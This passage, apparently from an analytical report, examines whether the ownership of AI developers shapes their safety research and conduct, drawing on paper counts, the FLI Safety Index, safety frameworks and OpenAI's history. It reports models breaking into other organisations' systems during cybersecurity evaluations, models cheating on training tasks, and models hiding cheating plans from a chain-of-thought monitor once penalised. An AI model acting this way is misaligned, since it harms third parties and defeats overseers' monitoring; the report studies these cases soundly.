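Other nonprofits do research closer to existing models. METR tests what AI agents can do and is best known for measuring the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks would take a person. FAR.AI, founded in July 2022, had 12 full-time staff and had produced 13 papers by December 2023, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). The papers covered robustness, value alignment and ways of evaluating models. Some of this research would also be useful to product teams, so nonprofits don't always study questions far removed from existing models.

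Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had ten papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2025. *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (UK AISI, 2025) describes their subjects as ranging from safeguards against misuse to early signs that people could lose control of AI. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with slightly fewer papers for the whole of 2025, though the two lists have different entry rules. UK AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, which counts of papers leave out.

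The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory publishes more like a company, because it trains models. In July 2025 it released SafeWork-R1, a model built to show that safety and capability can improve together, as they should under its AI-45° Law. It also tested other developers' models against its risk framework. Its work on training methods is some evidence against the prediction that state laboratories are slow to invent.

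Other state-backed bodies in China write mainly about policy. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance helped lead the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assesses how prepared 24 countries are for AI risks. It treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and says that what could trigger a catastrophe is still poorly understood. Those priorities are closer to the British institute's focus on security than to long-term alignment research.

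No available count compares nonprofits, state laboratories and companies. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collects 1,780 papers on AI safety, some of them from the websites of 35 research groups and individual authors. But it compares safety research with AI ethics and doesn't sort the safety papers by owner. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a research project at Georgetown University, ranks institutions, with Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford at the top. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, enters the top ten only when the ranking is limited to highly cited articles.

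*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* comes closest to a comparison. It names the organisation that led each conference paper. Two nonprofits led the most, MATS with 48 papers and the Montreal research institute Mila with 46, followed by Google DeepMind with 42. The published summary gives no totals for METR, FAR.AI, Redwood, the British institute or the Shanghai laboratory.

The nonprofits' lead is not very solid. Many MATS researchers work under supervisors from companies, and the survey acknowledges crediting papers to Mila more generously than to companies. If every paper with at least one author from an organisation counts, Google DeepMind's total rises to 107, with OpenAI at 74 and Anthropic at 51. Nonprofits and companies produce much of this research together, which makes it difficult to credit to one kind of owner.

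Authors thanked Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, for funding in 120 of the surveyed papers, 12 times as many papers as for the next charitable funder. But the share of safety papers connected to specialist groups or funders fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth in papers came from researchers outside these groups and funders.

### Research that developers hold back

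In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Current and former researchers described a stricter review process and a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic". One said the company had stopped research showing that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals.

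A person close to Google DeepMind told the newspaper that the changes saved researchers from spending time on papers that would never be approved. The person said the company still published hundreds of papers a year and did not block work on security flaws, though it gave the affected developer time to fix them before publication. The reply doesn't directly address the complaint about unflattering comparisons with rivals.

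The publication figures partly support the report. Strauss and colleagues found that public AI research declined at many institutions between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that competition and DeepMind's new responsibility for building Gemini were among the causes. DeepMind's safety papers declined more gently. The Future of Life Institute counted 13 in 2023, 9 in 2025, and already 7 in the first five months of 2026. The new rules may have affected capabilities research more than safety research.

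Companies were publishing less at conferences well before this. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) looked at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of papers with an industry author had fallen from a peak between 2018 and 2021. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the most capable AI systems are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold their training code and the amount of data they trained on. Google has been a public company since 2004, so a change of owner can't explain why it became more secretive twenty years later. Competition is a better explanation, and it affects private developers too.

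Some secrecy protects the public. A paper on how to defend a model against attack can also show attackers how to get past the defence, so Delaney and colleagues think companies may do more robustness research than their publications suggest. A safety method might also make models more capable, and publishing it would then help rivals or foreign governments. Interpretability research is safer to publish, which could be part of the reason it makes up so much of the published work. Researchers also sometimes leave work unpublished because they don't want to spend weeks writing a paper.

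State laboratories also withhold some information. Britain's institute said in 2024 that it kept the details of its testing methods confidential because developers could use them to prepare a model to pass. It planned to publish only some of its results and to leave out material that was commercially sensitive or affected national security. The World Internet Conference report acknowledges that military AI is an important part of the subject but does not examine it. Economic theory predicts that state laboratories will share their findings more freely than companies, but this is more accurate for general methods than for tests of particular models.

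### What industry-funded research looks like

Companies also influence research through the outside scientists they pay. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that thanked a company for funding reached 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, about 12% of company-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or charitable funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

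Companies may get more citations because they pick promising scientists and provide more computing power, so the figures don't prove that funding changed anyone's conclusions. The study also covers all AI research and stops before most of today's safety papers appeared.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, explain how a company can distort a field without anyone faking a result. It can fund scientists who already hold views that suit it and let them work freely. Those scientists' careers advance faster, and over time more people in the field share their views. The paper calls this process industrial selection. Research in medicine shows a similar pattern, in which studies funded by drug companies report better results for the drugs than other studies do.

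A company can also set different standards for good and bad news. When Meta's own researchers studied whether Facebook improved well-being, they accepted a result if the probability of seeing one as large by chance was below 10%. A joint study with academics on the 2020 American election used a stricter standard. It found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a 1.5% probability of seeing a result that large by chance. Correcting for the many effects under study raised that probability to 7.6%, and the researchers treated the result as not significant, although it would have met the standard Meta used for well-being. The stricter standard is good practice, but a company that applies it only to possible harms will find fewer of them.

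The same thing could happen in alignment research. Suppose a developer privately tries five independent versions of a test for deception, each of which misses a deceptive model half the time. A deceptive model has about a 97% chance of passing at least one. If the developer publishes only that test, the report will be accurate but falsely reassuring.

Most of the examples in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' article come from Meta and Google, and many became known because staff leaked documents or spoke out. Both companies are publicly traded, but they are also large and have existed for many years, so there have been more chances for leaks. A lack of similar stories about smaller private developers is therefore weak evidence that those developers publish everything they find.

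### What a count of papers leaves out

Paper counts also contain plain mistakes. Delaney and colleagues corrected their first version because a programming error had left out relevant papers. Their search also missed DeepMind's work on how AI systems cooperate, partly because the titles lacked the right search terms. Strauss and colleagues found that their data included only an early version of one of OpenAI's best-known alignment papers, on training models to follow instructions, with no record of its citations. The published paper had about 13,000 citations, more than several universities in the study received for all their generative AI papers.

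Even in a complete list, a short blog post and a two-year project would each count as one entry. When compiling the *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, Stein-Perlman hoped to fix this by asking alignment researchers to score each paper's quality. He gave up largely because he expected difficulty finding willing scorers. Citations are a poor substitute because a paper from a famous company attracts attention whatever its quality.

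Publication counts also favour research that readily produces papers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) says that it mostly captures problems on which someone could already write a paper. A team could publish every few months by making small improvements to existing tests, but might publish nothing in two years of work on a vague but important question. If nonprofits support more speculative work, as economic theory predicts, they could therefore look less productive than companies.

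Developers decide separately what to fund and what to publish, so the number of people working on each topic would be better evidence of their priorities than their publications. According to rough figures from Arb Research, the safety team makes up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies.

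## How developers act on safety findings

Staff numbers and papers show what a developer studies, but not what it does when the research turns up something worrying.

### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' conduct twice a year in its AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous abilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the grades to numbers (A is 4.0 and F is 0), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

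| Developer | Ownership on 3 June 2026 | Score | Grade | Score without the governance domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private PBC with a trust | 2.66 | C+ | 2.53–2.59 |
| OpenAI | Private PBC under a foundation | 2.28 | C | 2.28–2.34 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a public company | 2.01 | C | 2.01–2.07 |
| Meta | Public company | 1.32 | D+ | 1.24–1.32 |
| Z.ai | Public company since January 2026 | 0.88 | D- | 0.92–1.06 |
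| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a public company | 0.87 | D- | 0.84–0.90 |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which was still private | 0.65 | F | 0.64–0.78 |
| DeepSeek | Private | 0.47 | F | 0.42–0.56 |
| Mistral | Private | 0.33 | F | 0.26–0.40 |

The four public companies average 1.27 and the five private ones average 1.28, so a stock market listing makes no visible difference. Scores vary far more within the two groups than between them, from 0.87 to 2.01 among the public companies and from 0.33 to 2.66 among the private ones.

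Dividing the private companies by structure gives a very different result. Anthropic and OpenAI, where a body with a public mission appoints directors, average 2.47, while the conventional private companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, average 0.48. The gap is much larger than the spread within either group, which is less than 0.4.

This evidence for special structures rests on only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic was founded by people who had left OpenAI. Both are also much richer than DeepSeek or Mistral. Google DeepMind has no such structure but scores only 0.27 below OpenAI. It scores 0.69 above Meta, despite their similar ownership.

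Nationality also matters because Chinese companies must follow binding rules on registering algorithms and assessing security before release, which may give them less reason to publish voluntary commitments. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules to make the comparison fairer, but a low score for DeepSeek may still partly reflect how Chinese companies deal with regulators.

### Credit for structure

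The index total cannot show whether a special legal structure works, because reviewers give companies credit for having one. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company's legal form includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. A company with such commitments would score higher for having them even if they did not change how it behaved.

This indicator belongs to the governance domain, which makes up a sixth of the total. The Future of Life Institute publishes domain results only as letters, but each letter covers a known range. Anthropic's B in governance, for example, means a score of at least 3.0 and less than 3.3. Its six domain scores average 2.66, so they add up to 15.96. Subtracting the governance score leaves between 12.66 and 12.96, an average of 2.53 to 2.59 across the other five domains. The last column of the table shows this range for each company.

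The ranking stays the same when governance is excluded, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.38 to between 0.20 and 0.32. Credit for governance therefore explains part of that lead, but very little of the gap between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked developers.

Dropping the domain also discards some evidence about conduct, since its other three indicators concern whistleblowers. Meta's written whistleblower policy was reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement not to criticise it.

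The index also gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey, and the four that did not answer have the four lowest scores. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who release their models' weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. The index leaves out nonprofits and state laboratories, so it cannot be used to test economic theory's predictions about them.

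### Scores for written rules

Many developers publish safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set rules for testing models and responding to dangerous ones. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave firm promises higher scores than phrases like "may consider".

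| Ownership in December 2025 | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| PBC with a mission body appointing directors | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33% | 34% |
| Public company, or part of one | Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18%, Amazon 18%, NVIDIA 16%, Naver 10% | 17% |
| Conventional private company | xAI 16%, Magic 11%, Cohere 8% | 12% |
| Private company with state-linked investors | G42, of Abu Dhabi, 24% | 24% |

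The order is the same as in the index, and governance presents the same difficulty. A quarter of each score depends on rules about who makes decisions and who checks them. Without that quarter, OpenAI scores 33%, Anthropic 29%, and Meta and Google DeepMind 23% each. The average gap between the two PBCs and Meta and Google DeepMind falls from 13 percentage points to about 8. G42's high score deserves some caution because SaferAI, which did the grading, had helped write G42's framework.

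All of these scores are low. A company that copied the best existing rule on every criterion would score 54%, so even Anthropic and OpenAI left out many protections that a competitor had already adopted.

Good rules also do not guarantee that a developer will act responsibly. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a report on its safety tests, despite a commitment to share such results. xAI's draft framework set specific danger levels, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber-attacks. xAI removed them from the final version, which it published that August.

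### Weakened pledges to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once pledged to pause if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that all four had weakened or abandoned those pledges by June 2026.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training a model whose capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

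The other companies gave much the same reason. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to announce any such change. Google DeepMind wrote that its protections would reduce the risk to society only if other developers adopted similar ones, and that its own adoption might depend on theirs. The institute's reviewers thought this condition applied to "all the developers", including Meta.

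These four companies had different owners but moved in the same direction, and having a trust or foundation did not prevent the change. This fits the prediction that intense competition makes owners behave alike.

The weakened pledges do not show that these four companies care less about safety than companies like Mistral, which had no comparable pledge to weaken. How reliable the old promises were is also hard to judge, because no company had yet had to make a large sacrifice to keep one. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work, though neither still had a firm pledge to do so.

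### Two companies' responses to similar incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity evaluations. The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

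| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known incident | Unauthorised activity in May, intrusion into Hugging Face in July | January 2026 |
| Staff first noticed signs | Late May | 23 July |
| Staff understood what had happened | 19–20 July | 24 July for three incidents, August for a fourth |
| Company told those affected | 20–21 July | From 27 July |
| Company told the public | 21 July | 30 July |
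| Main pauses | Two weeks of training on models meant for release; the largest planned run was still on hold in late August | Cybersecurity evaluations, and riskier training for several weeks |

OpenAI had earlier chances to act. One of its teams saw suspicious activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand its significance, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI also had monitoring software, which it ran on much of its models' other activity but not on those evaluations. According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it was using by late August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

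OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach within a day of learning that its models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had announced the breach five days earlier, without knowing who was responsible, and had gone to the police. OpenAI therefore had little to gain from staying quiet.

The Record reported that the affected organisations had not noticed Anthropic's incidents, so Anthropic could more easily have kept them secret. But it started looking only after OpenAI's announcement, and by then some of the incidents were months old. Its first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs and missed one incident. After finding that one in August, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

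Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because a mistake had left the test systems connected to the internet. After more research it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to misread evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic published this later account even though it made its models look worse. It then added tests for this behaviour to its pre-release checks.

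Both companies made changes that required substantial resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. After the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Anthropic built software that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment, and asked outside testers to commit to stricter rules.

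Action a company takes before an incident becomes public is better evidence of its priorities, because it faces less outside pressure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three examples. In February, the company threw away three days of training after seeing signs that a model was learning to cheat. In April, it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. These efforts did not cover the outside evaluations where the incidents happened.

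The two responses provide little evidence about the effect of ownership, because both companies were privately held public benefit corporations that summer. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when bad news could have lowered the price. Its disclosure is weak evidence against the idea that an approaching listing keeps a company quiet, because a company that hides important facts from investors can also face lawsuits.

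At OpenAI, the board committee that can halt releases oversaw the review. OpenAI (2026) described regular briefings to the committee, but this doesn't establish whether the directors or the executives decided to pause training. Knowing who decided would help show whether the company's structure made a difference.

State ownership did not prevent a similar incident. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing. In this case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

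The incidents also cast some doubt on the index. Its reviewers had just ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad range of tests, but OpenAI's incident happened during testing. However, the reviewers had warned that companies paid too little attention to the risks of using models internally before release.

### Pressures on every owner

After the incidents, people at several developers called for a coordinated way to slow AI development. The commentator Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures from developers' employees on a July letter, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter called on the American government to support international work on the technical and political tools that a slowdown would need. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

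The companies' leaders went further in September. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?* that Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow the pace of improvement and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the direction but thought the details needed work.

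A company can give evaluators access on its own. Slowing down is harder because the developer may fall behind rivals that continue. Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had expressed support for a possible pause earlier in the year, but the Future of Life Institute found that none had offered to pause first.

Companies' lobbying does not always match their leaders' words. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), New York legislator Alex Bores criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. The index reviewers saw a similar gap between Hassabis's public statements and Google's political activity. OpenAI is under a foundation and Google has ordinary shareholders, so the gap is not limited to one kind of owner. Anthropic received generally favourable comments for its work on regulation.

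How long a voluntary slowdown lasts may depend on competition. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, welcomed the company's pause as a possible guide for others, but Axios wrote in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that there was no assurance OpenAI or Anthropic would keep giving themselves enough time. Several senior people had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems.

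The American government has since set the same deadlines for companies with different owners. The deadlines are part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

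If all six meet the deadlines, having a safety team or an auditor will no longer distinguish one kind of owner from another. The teams could still do very different work. One company's team might study whether models deceive their testers, while another's might work mainly on cybersecurity and misuse.

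## Developers whose ownership changed

Anthropic and Meta differ in their founders, products and wealth as well as their ownership, so a comparison between them doesn't isolate the effect of ownership. Comparing one developer before and after a change of owner removes many of these differences, because the developer stays in the same country and often keeps the same leaders and research culture. OpenAI, DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have all changed ownership.

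### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Suppose 20% of a developer's researchers work on alignment before a sale and 12% after it. If the founders still run the company, their outlook probably doesn't explain the fall of 8 percentage points. But models will have become more capable over the same period, and rivals may have caught up, either of which could also have lowered the share. If the share fell from 18% to 13% at a similar developer that kept its owner, something other than ownership probably accounts for about 5 of the 8 points. The remaining 3 could be due to the new owner, or to anything else that happened only at the developer that was sold.

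Economists call this method difference in differences. It requires a second developer that changed in the way OpenAI would have if OpenAI's ownership had stayed the same, and OpenAI is so unusual that there may not be one.

Developers also choose when to change owners. They usually do it to raise money for computing power, which they need because models are improving and competitors are close. The same conditions push them towards products that sell. A change of owner and a shift away from long-term research can therefore happen together even if neither caused the other.

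The order of events gives limited evidence about what caused a change in priorities. If a developer's priorities changed before its ownership did, the new owner is an unlikely cause, unless managers were already preparing for the new owner.

### OpenAI as a nonprofit, 2015–2019

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. They made it a nonprofit so that its work would be "unencumbered by profit incentives", a phrase the Future of Life Institute quotes.

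OpenAI's early alignment research dealt with systems much simpler than today's. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. They trained an AI system to predict the answers, then trained the robot to move in ways the system predicted people would choose. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the robot a backflip, which is very hard to define in code. OpenAI researchers proposed the debate method in 2018.

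This fits the prediction that a nonprofit will study questions far from any product, since OpenAI had nothing to sell. But OpenAI did the backflip research jointly with DeepMind, which already belonged to Google, so one of the most influential methods in alignment came from both a nonprofit and a listed company.

OpenAI later became much less open, but not at the same times as its ownership changed. In January 2016, less than a month after the launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense for OpenAI to share less as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. OpenAI published the emails in 2024, after Musk sued it.

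| Model | Legal form | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Nonprofit | A small version, with the full model nine months later |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Capped-profit | A detailed paper and paid access, but not the weights |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Capped-profit | Paid access and a report that left out the model's size and training method |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Capped-profit | The weights, free to download |

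OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 a month before it announced its capped-profit company, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. Its leaders were already planning the new structure, so the timing doesn't rule out a commercial motive, but OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2. OpenAI was most secretive about GPT-4, four years after the restructuring, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. It later released model weights again without any change of owner, while Chinese developers were giving away strong models.

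OpenAI had almost no revenue as a nonprofit, so it never faced a hard choice between revenue and safety. Nobody knows whether it would have held back a model worth billions of dollars, and it probably couldn't have afforded to build one. It raised about $130 million in donations, but by 2017 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions a year, mostly for computing power. The rising cost of AI therefore came before the new structure and was a large part of the reason for it.

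### OpenAI with a profit cap, 2019–2025

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 the following June. Selling access gave OpenAI's research on human feedback a commercial use. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained with human feedback to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, which it released that November. A nonprofit had first paid for this line of alignment research with no product in view, but by then any owner had a commercial reason to fund it.

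The alignment team also lost many of its senior people. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020. He started Anthropic with six former colleagues, including Chris Olah, who had led interpretability research at OpenAI. Any drop in OpenAI's interpretability output after 2020 would partly reflect these departures.

Amodei rejected the idea that the new structure or Microsoft's money caused these departures in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself, and that the disagreement was over how to do such things and whether he could trust the leaders' motives. By then Amodei ran a company that sold AI and had taken money from Amazon and Google, so he had some reason to play down an objection to commerce. Still, his account makes leadership at least as good an explanation as ownership.

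The time OpenAI spent on safety tests shrank while its legal form stayed the same. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In May 2024, according to the Washington Post, staff had to fit the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. GPT-4o was a smaller advance than GPT-4, which might justify some of the difference. But OpenAI also faced much stronger competition than in early 2023, and it launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference.

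Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, was directly involved in one incident. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. OpenAI's nonprofit could appoint OpenAI's directors, but it did not control Microsoft, which ran OpenAI's models.

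### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed their letter. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

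Ownership partly explains the board's defeat. Employees were about to sell some of their stock in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have made the stock nearly worthless. Staff at an ordinary nonprofit would have had no stock to lose. But the board also gave employees almost no explanation, many of them admired Altman, and all of them had jobs at stake. Nonprofit staff might have revolted for those reasons too, though Microsoft would have been less likely to offer them all work.

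The law firm WilmerHale completed its review in March 2024, after examining more than 30,000 documents. It attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust between him and the board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development and the company's finances as the cause, and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI has not published the full report.

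Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in May 2024 that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, trust and safety are harder to separate than the summary suggests, because directors can't supervise safety work without reliable information about it from the chief executive.

Control of OpenAI changed in November 2023 without a change in ownership. The board lost three members who focused on the safety of highly capable AI, according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo told the magazine that his worries about OpenAI's culture had begun before then. He also described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about AI risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments increasingly influenced what they could publish.

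### The closing of the Superalignment team

The Superalignment team, to which OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power, lasted ten months. Its best-known paper, from December 2023, tested whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. The researchers had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label a set of tasks, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the wrong ones. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than the weaker model, and with some adjustments it came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

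That research had little immediate use in a product, and economic theory predicts that companies with profit-seeking investors will neglect such work. OpenAI had such investors but funded the research anyway. In May 2024, it closed the team and moved the remaining members to other groups. OpenAI's legal form was the same when it created the team and when it closed it, so the form alone can't explain both decisions. Between the two decisions, the board changed, ChatGPT became a very large business, and the team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned.

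In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Most signatories came from OpenAI, but one current and one former Google DeepMind employee also signed. They evidently thought the problem affected both an ordinary listed company and a business controlled by a nonprofit.

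Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already given OpenAI's side in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They pointed to the work that went into releasing GPT-4 safely, cited the Preparedness Framework, and promised to raise the standard of safety work with each new model. VentureBeat reported that when OpenAI announced it had begun training its next leading model, it also announced a new Safety and Security Committee that included many of its directors. The committee can now halt a release.

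OpenAI's capped-profit form let it use employees' stock to discourage criticism, which a charity could not have done. This is one of the clearest links between OpenAI's ownership and what its safety researchers could say in public. Departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing stock they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the condition in May 2024, after the news site Vox reported it.

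A month before the team closed, OpenAI had fired one of its members, Leopold Aschenbrenner. *OpenAI #8*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, discusses Aschenbrenner's account, in which he shared a safety document with three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything he thought sensitive, and OpenAI treated this as a leak. He had also annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that the memo was the reason he was fired.

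OpenAI kept doing alignment research after closing the team. In March 2025 its researchers studied models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When a model planned to cheat on a coding task, it often wrote the plan in its chain of thought, where a second model could detect it. When the researchers penalised the model for such thoughts, it kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. They advised developers not to train models this way, even though unfiltered reasoning is awkward to show to customers.

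### OpenAI as a public benefit corporation

OpenAI changed its form again to secure funding. Fortune reported that it had to complete its restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank. The plan OpenAI announced in December 2024 would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. After the protests by former employees and others, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and the business became a PBC that October.

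Before OpenAI became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025, it had already closed the Superalignment team, dismissed Aschenbrenner, shortened its safety tests and loosened its safety framework. The PBC form therefore can't have caused these changes. Preparing for the conversion could have, but OpenAI announced its plan to convert seven months after it closed the team.

The PBC has existed for only about 13 months, and the evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training from human feedback, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he gave subjective estimates of a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and a 15% chance within three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor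 the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable. He also wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

OpenAI's alignment researchers still worked on questions far from any product. Three of them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describe in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* work on safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use), on tests for misalignment, and on a decline in how well people could monitor the chain of thought of OpenAI's Astra models. They also describe an attempt to get several companies to agree on limits to models that nobody can monitor. By 10 September OpenAI was nonetheless selling a version of ChatGPT for banks that ran on GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026).

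### The postponed listing

Altman told Fortune on 11 September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment". Three days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI developers of recklessness, and others in the industry had begun to call for a slowdown.

If safety was the real reason for delaying its IPO, OpenAI passed up a chance to raise money and let its investors sell shares, after they had invested more than $180 billion (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In that case, concern about safety was also influencing ownership, and not only the other way round. This would complicate any later study of the listing, because if OpenAI waits to list until its leaders feel that safety is under control, the years before and after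 will differ for reasons unrelated to shareholders.

But the 2027 date came before the safety explanation. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff earlier that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) counts three successive reasons for the same date (valuation, readiness and safety) and adds that the change in reasons does not make the safety reason untrue.

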